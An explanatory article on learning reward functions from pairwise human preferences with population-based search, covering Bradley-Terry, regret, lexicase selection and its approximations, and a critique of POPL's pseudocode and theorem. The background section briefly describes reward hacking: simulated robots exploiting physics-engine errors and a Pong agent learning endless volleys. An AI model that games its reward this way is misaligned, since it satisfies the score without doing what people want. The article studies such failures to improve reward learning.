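# Learning reward functions from pairwise human preferences by population-based selection

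## Background: from pairwise answers to a population of candidates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step of behaviour. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write this rule. One remedy is to show people two pieces of behaviour, ask which is better, and use many such answers to infer a reward function that would explain them. Most such systems fit one reward function to all the answers. A smaller line of work keeps a population of possible reward functions, or of possible agents, copies the members that agree with the answers, changes the copies slightly at random, and repeats.

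### Reward functions, policies and comparisons

At each step, an agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, and the surroundings move to a new state. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines a reward function as a map from the old state, the action and the new state to a number, and a policy as a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A language model is a policy in this sense, where the state is the text so far and the action is the continuation it produces. Training adjusts the policy to maximize total reward, whether or not the rewards reflect what anyone wanted.

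A reward function can be hard to specify. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, but it isn't clear which function. A rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well without doing what people want. Powers, Pell and Bongard, in *A Framework for Search and Application Agnostic Interactive Optimization*, describe virtual robots rewarded for jumping high. A search may find movements that exploit errors in the physics simulator and fling pieces of the robot into the air. A programmer can patch that exploit, but a physical robot with the same objective could also climb the side of a building.

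Reward functions are hard to write partly because people can recognise good behaviour without being able to state it as a formula, as a passenger does with good driving. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), whose system *REvolve* evolves reward functions for simulated cars and robots, connect this with Polanyi's paradox, that we know more than we can tell. Even experts still commonly arrive at their reward functions by trial and error, as Shi and Knox (2026) note in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*.

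People could demonstrate the task instead, but only if they can do it themselves, which rules out a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. They could also score each behaviour, but Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than absolute scores. To test the two without human inconsistency, they also trained one version of their system on the true total reward of each clip and another on comparisons alone. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither version was consistently better. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological experiments in which people found relative judgments easier and made them more consistently. People giving scores have to hold a scale in working memory,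 and that scale drifts.

A comparison is one recorded answer about which of two items is better. The items may be two responses from a language model or two segments, which are short stretches of recorded states and actions. In the 2017 experiments, the segments lasted one to two seconds, and a contractor needed three to five seconds to judge a pair.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the single reward model

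To learn from comparisons in the usual way one needs a formula that links scores to choices. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If f(A) and f(B) are the scores of two items, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^(β·f(A)) / (e^(β·f(A)) + e^(β·f(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(f(A) − f(B))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. With β equal to 1, scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, and so do scores of 102 and 101. The parameter β expresses confidence in the answers. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option. At β = 5, the same one-point gap gives 99.3%, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the higher score approaches 100%. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses this notation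 and introduces a population method called POPL. Bewley and colleagues instead use β for a temperature, the inverse of confidence. Many authors leave β out because multiplying every reward by two has the same effect as doubling β.

Fitting a single reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded answers most probable, which is called maximum likelihood. A program does this by minimising the sum of −log P(the answer the person gave) over all comparisons. Suppose the current model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. If the person chose A, that comparison adds 0.31 to the sum; if the person chose B, it adds 1.31. The program then adjusts the parameters to lower the total, and repeats. Christiano and colleagues also included a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human raters make some errors however obvious the better clip is.

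Much of the interest in populations comes from the fact that this fit can't distinguish a group that disagrees from one that is nearly indifferent. If 60 people out of 100 prefer A and 40 prefer B, the best-fitting gap at β = 1 is about 0.41, which yields 60%. The same small gap would come from 100 people who all find the two items nearly equal. When hidden context (something that affects the answers and is missing from the data) lies behind the split, a single score can't represent it.

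### What a segment's score should measure

The formula leaves open what f is for a segment. The standard choice is partial return, the sum of the rewards along the segment. Knox and colleagues consider this a poor description of how people judge, and propose regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

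where V* of a state is the most reward an agent could still collect from there. Take a task that costs one point per step until the agent reaches a goal, and two segments that both start five steps from the goal and last two steps. One walks toward the goal and ends three steps away. The other walks off in the opposite direction and ends seven steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts a coin toss. The regrets are 0 and 4, and the regret model gives the first segment a 98% chance. Most people would surely side with the regret model here.

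Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also tended to produce better policies. They proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the right optimal policies, while comparisons based on partial return may not be, for instance when each segment is a single step. However, V* depends on the reward function under test, so calculating regret exactly means solving the task again for each one. Knox and colleagues used an approximation in their experiments. The regret model also assumes that the judge can recognize good play, which is doubtful for a novice watching chess.

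Both models give identical probabilities if the two segments start in the same state, end where the task ends, and have predictable transitions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a similar setup, comparing whole trajectories and labelling its simulated comparisons by summed reward. Comparing whole trajectories makes it harder to work out which of the many steps led to the preference.

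### The population loop

A population search replaces the single fit with a cycle. A candidate is one member of the population, either a reward function or a policy.

1. Create a set of candidates. POPL starts from random ones. *EvoNav* (2026), which evolves rewards for robot navigation, has a language model produce variants of a simple template: a bonus for arriving, a penalty for collision, and a term for distance to the goal.
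2. Test the candidates on the comparisons.
3. Select. Each selection event draws one candidate to copy into the next generation, and a strong candidate may win several draws. POPL uses lexicase selection for this, which filters the population through one comparison after another.
4. Perturb the copies by adding mutation noise, small random changes, to their parameters.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of generations, or until average performance stops improving.
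6. Use the result. One can pick the candidate that best matches a few answers from a particular user, average the scores of all candidates, or take a low percentile of the scores as a cautious estimate.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used all three endings in different experiments. The loop in their pseudocode ends with a perturbation, so the candidates it returns have changed since they were last tested. Testing them again before use takes little extra work when the comparisons are already stored.

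### When a candidate passes

In step 2, a reward function passes a comparison when its rewards along the preferred segment sum to more than its rewards along the other one. A policy passes when the log-probabilities it gives to the actions in the preferred segment, each in the state where the action occurred, sum to more than those for the other segment. If a policy gives the two actions of the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and those of the other segment 0.9 and 0.2, the sums are −1.20 and −1.71 and the policy passes. (The products, 0.30 and 0.18, are in the same order.) Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues took the policy criterion from contrastive preference learning, a method that trains policies directly on comparisons and is based on the regret model. The criterion makes sense only for segments of similar length, since every extra action with a probability below 1 lowers the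 sum.

The pass test ignores the size of the score difference, so a candidate that scores the pair 2.01 to 2.00 passes just as one that scores it 10 to 0 does. β has no effect either, because any positive β gives the higher-scoring option a probability above 50%. Bewley and colleagues call the number of failures the 0-1 loss. It stays constant as parameters change until some pair changes order, and then it jumps, so methods that follow a slope can't use it. Selection doesn't need a slope, so it can work on objects that have none, such as computer programs or decision trees. Bewley and colleagues did not use a population, but they grew tree-shaped reward functions by adding whichever rule removed the most failures. They found a likelihood-based criterion far slower and more prone to overfitting. This is some evidence that a count of passes and failures carries enough information to learn from.

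### The linear case

A linear reward has the form w·φ, where φ is a list of measurable features of a step and w is a list of weights. Each feature is multiplied by its weight, and the results are added up. Let d be the features summed over the preferred segment minus the features summed over the rejected one. The candidate w passes the test exactly when w·d is above 0.

Suppose the features are kilometres driven and hard brakings, and a person prefers a trip of 8 km with one hard braking to a trip of 10 km with four. Then d = (−2, −3). A candidate with weights (1, −1) gives −2 + 3 = 1 and passes. A candidate with weights (1, −0.5) gives −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 and fails. With the weight on distance fixed at 1, a hard braking must lower the reward by more than two thirds of a kilometre raises it. Suppose the person also prefers 6 km with two hard brakings to 1 km with one. Then d = (5, 1), and a hard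 braking must lower the reward by less than 5 km raises it. The candidates that pass both comparisons therefore have a weight on hard brakings between −5 and −2/3.

Each comparison thus divides the weight space with a flat boundary through the origin, with passing candidates on one side and failing ones on the other. The two sides are exact halves, because if w passes then −w fails. Shi and Knox point out that only the direction of w matters, since (10, −10) ranks everything in the same order as (1, −1). *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) applies the same sign test to imaginary trajectories, and the answers constrain w even though some of those trajectories may be physically impossible.

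Later comparisons may not halve the remaining candidates, since a second question much like the first removes almost none of them. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, measure the reduction in bits, with one bit for each halving. They show that a learner choosing its own questions gains at most one bit per answer on average, because it doesn't know the answer beforehand. A teacher who knows the target can pick a pair that removes, say, three quarters of the remaining candidates, which is two bits.

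The loop has a perturbation step because filtering alone runs out of candidates. An ideal question halves the population, so ten of them would reduce 1,000 random candidates to about one. Learning a reward with dozens of features takes many more answers than that. Adding noise to the survivors creates new candidates close to them, where the next good candidate probably is.

A population isn't necessary when the reward is linear and the answers are consistent. Shi and Knox compute the centre of the region of weights w consistent with every answer so far, then construct the next question so that its boundary passes through that centre. The number of questions needed grows only a little faster than the number of features. A population becomes more useful when the reward is not linear, or when the answers conflict and no w is consistent with all of them.

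### What can evolve, and what one test costs

The candidate that takes the least computation to test is the last layer of a neural network. A programmer takes a trained network, freezes everything below the final layer, and evolves only the final weights. The frozen part turns each recorded item into a list of features once, and the program stores the list, so testing a candidate then takes a multiplication and a comparison. This is the linear case again, with learned features. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report that POPL runs on a reward model with 7 billion parameters in under an hour on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Their language-model experiment used 1,000 candidates and 100 generations, so an hour would allow less than 0.04 seconds for each of the 100,000 candidates. However, such a candidate can only reweight what the frozen network already detects.

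Policies can evolve in the same way. In POPL's simulated robot-arm tasks, the policy is a small network with 1,024 hidden units and four outputs, and only the roughly 4,000 weights connecting the hidden units to the outputs change. Testing a policy uses the probabilities it gives to recorded actions, so it doesn't require moving the arm.

Evolving adapters takes more computation. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a small set of extra weights that alters a language model while the original weights stay fixed. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolves 32 adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model for 50 generations. To test each adapter, the model answers 256 prompts, writing up to 512 tokens (word fragments) per answer. The run took 48 GPU-hours, or slightly under two GPU-minutes per test. Other models then score the answers for helpfulness and safety, and a fixed set of questions tests honesty,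 so human comparisons affect this search only indirectly. *ESSA* (2025) shrinks the search further by evolving only the adapters' singular values, the scaling factors that a standard decomposition extracts from a matrix. It needs no gradients, and each worker machine sends back only a random seed and a reward for each test.

Candidates written as program code take the most compute to test. In *REvolve* each candidate is a reward function in Python, which people can read and a language model can rewrite. To find out what behaviour it produces, Hazra and colleagues train an agent on it from scratch, and people must then watch the results. One generation of 16 candidates occupied 16 A100 GPUs for about 50 hours in the driving simulator and about 24 hours in the robot simulator. Each test therefore took about 50 or 24 GPU-hours, more than a million times the compute needed to test a last layer,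 which explains why the team could run only two repetitions of each experiment.

A reward function written as code can score recorded behaviour in a moment, without training an agent. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which studies a car-racing game, therefore generates many reward functions, measures how well each agrees with stored preferences, and trains agents only on the best ones.

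### Comparisons in advance and comparisons on the way

POPL uses comparisons collected before the search begins. It evaluates every generation on the same comparisons, so testing another thousand candidates takes more computing time but no more human effort. *REvolve* collects new judgments in every generation, using videos of the agents it has just trained. Ten people judge 20 pairs each, for a total of 200 comparisons per generation and about 1,400 over seven generations. The Gran Turismo system falls between the two. It starts with no stored preferences and adds new ones each round, but they come from a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, rather than from a person.

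Stored comparisons may not cover the situations an agent reaches as it improves. Christiano and colleagues got poor results for this reason when they collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. They tested a single averaged reward, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to a population. But a population faces the same kind of risk, and POPL's reward experiments don't test for it, because Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues check how the evolved reward functions rank items and never train an agent on them. Until someone does, collecting fresh comparisons during training seems safer wherever an agent will heavily optimize the learned reward.

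### Where the method comes from

Selection by human judgment began outside reinforcement learning. In interactive evolution, a program produces designs and a person decides which survive. A well-known example is Picbreeder, a 2008 system for evolving pictures collaboratively online. Judges get tired, so Powers and colleagues try to reduce their work by asking only whether a new design beats an earlier one and sorting the designs into a tree. If the tree is balanced, placing the thousandth design takes about ten questions. They tested this with simulated judges. Preferences entered the search for policies around 2011 with Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's work on preference-based policy learning. Their *APRIL* (2012) compared whole trajectories on small problems with hand-made features. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks and taught a simulated one-legged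 robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, gathered in less than an hour. Their single reward model became the standard approach. Work on populations resumed recently, with POPL and *REvolve* in 2024. *PB²* (2025) applies population-based methods to preference-based reinforcement learning.

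## Filtering candidates one comparison at a time

The simplest way for a population search to choose which candidates to copy is to take those that pass the most comparisons. POPL instead uses lexicase selection. For each place in the next generation, it goes through the comparisons in a new random order and removes the candidates that fail each one, until only one candidate is left. A candidate that agrees with only a minority of the answers can still win a place when some of those answers come early in the order.

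### Origin in genetic programming

Lexicase selection comes from genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by copying and altering those that do best on a list of tests. Lee Spector, later a co-author of POPL, introduced it in 2012 for problems that require different behaviour on different kinds of input. A program that handles one unusual kind of input and little else has a poor total score, but it may contain a piece of the solution that the rest of the population lacks. The name refers to lexicographic order, the order of words in a dictionary, where a later letter matters only if all the earlier ones match.

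*Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019) tests whether such programs matter by deleting the programs with the worst total error before selection. Lexicase selection tended to find fewer solutions as more programs were deleted. Tournament selection, which compares total scores, did about equally well even with 90% of the population deleted, because it seldom picked those programs anyway.

This supports POPL only indirectly. A program's tests don't normally contradict each other, so a correct program passes all of them, and narrow programs are useful as steps toward it. People's comparisons can contradict each other, and then no candidate passes them all. POPL keeps its specialists (candidates that pass nearly all of one group's comparisons and fail many of another's) in the final result.

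### One selection event

A single selection event goes as follows.

1. Put the whole population in a pool and the comparisons in a random order.
2. Take the first comparison and remove every candidate that fails it.
3. Do the same with the next comparison, and so on. If all the candidates still in the pool fail a comparison, skip it.
4. Stop when one candidate remains. If the comparisons run out first, draw one of the remaining candidates at random.

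The winner gets a place in the next generation. The next event starts with the whole population in a new order, so a candidate can win many places.

The skip rule follows from the original method. In genetic programming, scores are often graded, and each test keeps the programs with the lowest error among those still in the pool. If the remaining programs all do equally badly, they tie for the lowest error and all stay.

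The same rule handles contradictory human answers. Suppose one person prefers X to Y and another prefers Y to X. Whichever comparison comes first removes the candidates that disagree with it. All the survivors then fail the other comparison, so none are removed. If the data consists only of answers from 100 people, 60 of whom prefer X, candidates that rank X higher win 60% of the selection events and candidates that rank Y higher win 40%. A single reward model fitted to the same answers would score X slightly higher than Y.

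That 60/40 split does not depend on how many copies of each kind the population holds, as long as it holds at least one of each. Candidates with identical records stay or go together, so ten copies have the same total chance as one.

Two-valued scores suit this procedure. La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues (2017), in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection*, point out that continuous errors almost never tie, so the first test usually leaves one candidate and the other tests have no influence. To avoid this, ε-lexicase selection keeps every candidate within a margin ε of the best. Setting ε to zero gives the standard method, and the choice of ε can affect performance substantially, according to *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (2026). POPL doesn't need a margin because a candidate either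 passes or fails each test. If it instead favoured candidates that score the preferred item higher by a wide gap, multiplying all of a reward function's weights by 100 could make it win without changing any of its rankings.

The 2024 version of POPL also describes a softer test for people who answer inconsistently, in which a candidate passes with the probability it assigns to the recorded answer. The size of the weights then matters again, because larger weights make every pass or failure more certain. The 2025 revision describes only the plain pass-or-fail test.

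### The whole algorithm, corrected

POPL repeats the selection event until the next generation is full, then adds noise:

```
population ← p random candidates
repeat for N generations:
    table ← which candidate passes which comparison
    next ← empty list
    repeat p times:
        pool ← the whole population
        for each comparison k, in a new random order:
            passers ← members of pool that pass k
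            if passers is not empty:
                pool ← passers
            if pool has one member:
                stop filtering
        add a random member of pool to next
    population ← next, with random noise added to each member
return population
```

This differs in two places from the pseudocode that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues give. Theirs filters the variable that holds the population and never restores it, so the second selection event starts with only the survivors of the first. Usually there is one survivor, which is then selected for every remaining place. At the end of the generation, their version adds noise to this filtered pool instead of to the new population. A programmer who copied it exactly would have a single candidate from the second generation on, so there would be nothing to select from and the search would drift at random.

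The mistake is almost certainly only in the printed version. The paper's prose describes the correct procedure, and the language-model experiment samples 100 reward functions from a final generation of 1,000. La Cava and colleagues' pseudocode for lexicase selection also restores the full population at the start of each selection event.

### Four candidates and five comparisons

A small example shows how the chances come out.

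| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| B | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | 2 |
| C | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | 3 |
| D | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | 1 |

Each comparison has a one in five chance of coming first.

If comparison 1 comes first, it removes B and leaves A, C and D. Comparisons 2, 3 and 4 each remove D. Only 3 and 4 separate A from C, and they are equally likely to come in either order, so A and C each win half the time. Comparison 5 changes nothing because A, C and D all fail it.

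If comparison 2 comes first, A and C remain, and each again wins half the time. If comparison 3 comes first, A wins immediately.

If comparison 4 comes first, B and C remain. Of these, only C passes comparisons 1 and 2, only B passes comparison 5, and both fail comparison 3. The earliest of 1, 2 and 5 decides the winner, so C wins two times in three. If comparison 5 comes first, B wins at once.

| First comparison | A | B | C | D |
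|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2/5** | **4/15** | **1/3** | **0** |

La Cava and colleagues give the general formula. Write P(n, S, K) for the chance that candidate n wins when the pool is S and K is the set of comparisons still to come. Then

- P(n, S, K) = 1 if n is the only member of S;
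- P(n, S, K) = 1/|S| if K is empty;
- otherwise, P(n, S, K) = (1/|K|) × the sum of P(n, S_k, K without k) over every comparison k that n survives,

where S_k is what remains of the pool after comparison k, and |S| and |K| are the numbers of members.

A and C pass three comparisons each, but A wins more often because it alone passes comparison 3. B passes only two but still wins 27% of events, mostly because it alone passes comparison 5. A candidate therefore gains a large advantage by agreeing with an answer that few others agree with.

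Selection is random, so a small population can lose B by bad luck. With four selection events, the probability that B is never selected is (11/15)⁴, or 29%. With 1,000 events, it is practically zero. But even a large population can be too small for a large dataset. La Cava and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 events and 1,433 tests, any given test has only a 50% chance of coming first at least once in a generation.

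### Why a dominated candidate cannot win

D never wins. A passes every comparison D passes, so any comparison that removes A also removes D. A also passes comparisons 2 and 3, which D fails, so if both are still in the pool when either comparison comes up, A stays and D is removed. The same reasoning applies whenever one candidate dominates another, and La Cava and colleagues prove the same result for graded scores.

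With pass/fail scores, the converse is also true, and every non-dominated candidate has some chance of winning. If the order begins with all the comparisons such a candidate passes, it survives them, and any others that remain have passed them all too. None of the others can pass a further comparison, or it would dominate the candidate. They therefore have the same record as the candidate, and the final random draw can pick any of them, including the candidate.

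With graded scores, however, a program can never win even though no other program dominates it. La Cava and colleagues reproduce an example from Spector's 2012 paper with five programs and four tests, where one such program has errors of 1, 2, 4 and 3. It ties for the lowest error on the second test only, and whichever test comes next, one of the tied programs does better.

Candidates can easily avoid being dominated when there are many comparisons. Suppose there are 64 comparisons and 1,000 random candidates, each of which passes any given comparison independently with probability one half. The chance that one particular candidate passes every comparison another passes is (3/4)⁶⁴, or about one in 100 million, so most likely no candidate dominates any other. Real candidates are less independent, but the filter against dominated candidates may still remove very few in the early generations.

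The search makes progress because the non-dominated candidates have unequal chances of being selected. In the same imaginary population, each comparison removes about half the pool, so an event takes about ten comparisons to find a winner. The winner has passed roughly those ten and half of the other 54, or about 37 of the 64, while the average candidate passes 32. One generation of selection therefore raises the number of comparisons passed by about five, before mutation noise changes the copies.

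Some evidence from regression experiments suggests that this works better than selecting on dominance directly. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) compares ε-lexicase selection with a tournament that favours non-dominated programs. Lexicase selection did better on 13 datasets and worse on 5. Compared with Pareto tournament selection, it did better on 10 and worse on 2, but took much longer.

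All of this depends on which candidates are in the pool. Suppose mutation produces a candidate E that passes comparisons 1, 2, 3 and 4. E dominates A and C, whose chances fall to zero. E now wins 3/4 of the events and B wins 1/4. Until E appeared, the pool contained no evidence that A and C could be improved on. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They expect a large population to keep approaching the true set of non-dominated candidates over the generations, but they leave the conditions for reaching it to future work.

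### Does each group's best policy survive?

The case for using lexicase selection on human disagreement rests partly on a theorem by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues. They define a hidden context group as a set of people whose reward functions rank all the segments identically. According to their Theorem 1, without noise, every policy that is optimal for such a group is Pareto-optimal, among all possible policies, on the comparisons of all the groups together. If so, a search for Pareto-optimal policies does not exclude any policy that is optimal for a group.

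The theorem does not fit the paper's own definitions. The paper calls a policy Pareto-optimal relative to a set of others if it passes a comparison that none of the others pass. In the example above, A qualifies because only it passes comparison 3, and B qualifies because only it passes comparison 5. C does not qualify, because A also passes comparisons 1 and 2 and B also passes comparison 4. Yet no candidate dominates C, and lexicase selection picks it a third of the time.

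The definition would exclude every policy if it were applied to all possible policies. A policy still passes the same comparisons after a tiny change to its probabilities, so no policy is ever the only one to pass a given comparison. The argument clearly requires the usual definition, under which a candidate qualifies if no other candidate passes all the same comparisons and at least one more.

Even with the usual definition, the proof is incomplete, because passing a finite list of comparisons doesn't make a policy optimal. The proof assumes that a group's optimal policy passes all of that group's comparisons. The contradiction comes from claiming that a rival that does at least as well on every comparison would have to be the group's optimal policy. But a rival can pass all of the group's comparisons, pass one more from another group, and still be worse for the first group in situations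 the comparisons don't cover.

Extending the driving example from the background section shows this. In that example, one person's two answers fitted any braking weight between −5 and −2/3. Suppose this person's true weight is −1, and a second, more cautious person prefers 8 km with one hard braking to 10 km with two. A candidate passes this third comparison only if its braking weight is below −2. A candidate with a weight of −3 therefore passes all three comparisons, while the first person's true reward function passes two.

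The true reward function is therefore dominated, so lexicase selection will never choose it while the −3 candidate is in the pool. The first person would be left with a reward function that gives up almost 3 km to avoid one hard braking, though they would give up less than 1 km. This example uses reward functions and the theorem is about policies, but the paper makes the same claim for both, and the argument has the same flaw.

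Having every group answer every pair would repair the theorem. The first person would have preferred the 10 km trip in the third comparison, and the −3 candidate would have failed that answer. In general, whenever a group's optimal candidate failed a comparison, the group itself would have given the opposite answer for the same pair, and no rival can pass both. This is a reason to show the same pairs to many people when collecting data, instead of giving each person different ones.

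The repair still assumes that the optimal policy passes its own group's comparisons, which can also be false. An optimal policy that always takes the best action gives probability zero to any segment containing a mistake. When both segments contain one, the policy gives both zero and fails the comparison, even if the group finds one mistake much worse than the other. This problem doesn't arise in POPL's robot experiments because Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues generated the answers from the log-probabilities of a trained policy, so that policy passes by construction. When people answer the comparisons, the optimal policy isn't guaranteed to pass.

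Such a rival becomes more likely as the candidates become more flexible. A network flexible enough to memorise the data could pass every comparison except one side of each direct contradiction, and would dominate most honest candidates. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues assume regularisation, meaning a penalty or restriction that discourages overly complicated candidates. Their algorithm has no such penalty, but their experiments restrict the candidates by evolving only the last layer of the network.

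So Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee that POPL keeps a good candidate for each group. It may still do so in practice, and it found separate policies for two groups in a small simulated task. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that every candidate POPL keeps suits some group. C is non-dominated, but it may be a mixture of two groups' answers that suits neither, so a user still needs a way to pick from the final population.

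### Running time

Testing candidates is the slow part, but a program needs to do it only once per generation. It can store the result of each candidate on each comparison in a table, which has 640,000 entries for 1,000 candidates and 640 comparisons. Every selection event then reads from the table without running any candidate again.

In the worst case, an event reads the whole table, and filling 1,000 places takes 640 million reads. It usually takes far fewer. If each comparison removes half the pool, an event reads 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … entries, or about 2,000, and a generation needs about 2 million reads. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) similarly reports that the number of steps in one event is at worst the number of candidates times the number of tests, but is often closer to their sum in a diverse population. In *Epsilon-Lexicase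 Selection for Regression* (2019), whole runs with four versions of ε-lexicase selection took on average 5% longer than runs with tournament selection.

The worst case occurs when the candidates have become alike, because most comparisons then eliminate no candidates. *DALex* (Ni, Ding and Spector, 2024) reports this for image classifiers evolved with 50,000 training images as tests. Runs with one type of network took 11 hours, while runs with another type, which got closer to a perfect score on the training images, took 29 hours. A simple precaution is to merge candidates with identical rows in the table before selecting, then draw one of them at random if their row wins, which leaves each candidate's chance of being selected unchanged.

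### Using a sample of the comparisons

A program can also save time by using only some of the comparisons in each generation. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues did this in Minigrid, a grid world where POPL evolved policies for walking through one of two doors. They drew 640 comparisons every ten iterations, stored the network's features for them, and used a random 64 in each selection step. In the robot-arm tasks, they drew 512 every 25 iterations and used 256 at a time.

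Genetic programmers call this down-sampling and have had good results with it. On each of several programming problems, Ni and colleagues ran lexicase selection 100 times with all the tests and 100 times with a random quarter of them each generation. Down-sampling raised the number of successful runs from 12 to 66 on a problem involving replacing spaces with line breaks, and from 78 to 99 on one involving replacing negative numbers with zero. Each of these problems has a program that passes every test, so selecting on any quarter of the tests favors the same solution.

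When people disagree, a sample of comparisons can leave out a group entirely. If a small group gave 6 of the 640 comparisons, a random sample of 64 will contain none of them about 53% of the time. A candidate whose only advantage is passing those six may be dominated in such a sample. It then cannot be selected, and one such generation is enough to remove it from the population. A group that gave 32 of the 640 comparisons would be missing from only about 3% of samples, but a run of 1,000 steps would still include around 30 samples without it.

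The robot experiments sample 256 of 512 comparisons, so they are much less likely to miss a small group. A group with six answers would be missing from only about 1.5% of the samples. Reading the stored table takes very little time, so it seems better to use all the comparisons when small groups matter, and to sample only when testing the candidates becomes too slow.

### Exact chances and faster approximations

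The exact chance of winning was easy to calculate for four candidates, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical as comparisons are added. Five comparisons have 120 possible orders, and 64 have about 10⁸⁹. Dolson (2023), in *Calculating lexicase selection probabilities is NP-Hard*, proved that the general problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast method. She showed how to turn any set of logical conditions into a population where one candidate can win only if all the conditions can hold together. A fast way to calculate that candidate's chance of winning would therefore also show whether the conditions can hold together.

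Her construction uses scores from 0 to 3. In a pass/fail table, it is easy to tell whether a candidate can win at all, because it only has to be non-dominated. The proof therefore doesn't carry over directly to POPL, but this doesn't give a fast way to calculate a candidate's exact chance of winning.

Dolson also describes shortcuts that make the calculation manageable for larger populations. At each stage, one can drop dominated candidates, drop comparisons on which all remaining candidates tie, and solve the case of two remaining candidates directly. The calculation for A, B, C and D above used the same shortcuts. When an estimate is enough, a program can run many selection events and count how often each candidate wins. Ni and colleagues ran 50,000 events per generation to get such an estimate.

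*Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (Ding, Pantridge and Spector, 2023) describes plexicase, which replaces the repeated filtering with a formula that approximates each candidate's chance of selection. Plexicase first removes the dominated candidates. For each comparison, it then divides a total weight of 1 among the candidates that pass it, in proportion to how many comparisons each passes in total. A candidate's chance of selection is its average weight across all comparisons.

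In the example, D drops out, and A, B and C have totals of 3, 2 and 3. A and C split comparisons 1 and 2 equally. A gets all of comparison 3 and B gets all of comparison 5. B gets 2/5 of comparison 4 and C gets 3/5.

| Candidate | Exact chance | Plexicase |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.267 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Once the program has these probabilities, it can draw the whole next generation at once. Ding and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to ten times on programming problems. The program can also raise each probability to a power α and rescale. At α = 0 all non-dominated candidates have equal chances, and higher values favour the stronger ones. The best α varied by problem. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 increased the successes on one problem from 61 to 96 out of 100 but reduced them on another from 85 to 70.

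DALex, a method by Ni and colleagues, approximates the random order with random weights. For each selection event, it draws a number for every comparison from a normal distribution with a large standard deviation. The weight of a comparison is e raised to that number, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. DALex then selects the candidate whose failed comparisons have the smallest total weight.

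Suppose the numbers for comparisons 1 to 5 are 40, 10, −5, 22 and 0. Comparison 1 then weighs about 66 million times as much as comparison 4, which weighs about 163,000 times as much as comparison 2. B fails comparison 1, so it has by far the largest total. A and D fail comparison 4. C fails only comparisons 3 and 5, which weigh the least, so it has the smallest total and wins. Lexicase selection would also choose C if it took the comparisons in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3. The totals for a whole generation can be calculated as one matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly. On the slower of the two image classifiers, DALex cut the running time from 29 hours to 9, with nearly the same accuracy.

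The standard deviation controls how closely DALex follows lexicase selection. If it is too low, several light comparisons can outweigh a heavy one. Ni and colleagues used 20 for most of their programming experiments and recommend about 200 for problems that suit ordinary lexicase selection. The higher value could cause trouble when answers contradict each other, because two candidates may fail the same heavy comparison. Both totals then include the same large weight, and rounding can erase the much smaller weights that should separate them, so the program may choose a dominated candidate. A moderate value seems safer for preference data, preferably one checked against ordinary lexicase selection on a small sample.

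DALex has better evidence than plexicase, the other approximation, for large datasets. Plexicase was faster on the programming problems, but DALex matched lexicase selection's choices more closely on most of them. On large regression datasets, plexicase became slow and its results got worse. Ding and colleagues had reported an advantage for plexicase with down-sampling, including 88 successes to lexicase selection's 70 on a median-finding problem. After Ni and colleagues fixed a bug in the down-sampling code, plexicase had 60 successes and lexicase selection had 100.

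For about a thousand candidates and a few hundred comparisons, ordinary lexicase selection with a stored table is fast enough and avoids the approximation.

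## Selecting by total score, rating or tournament

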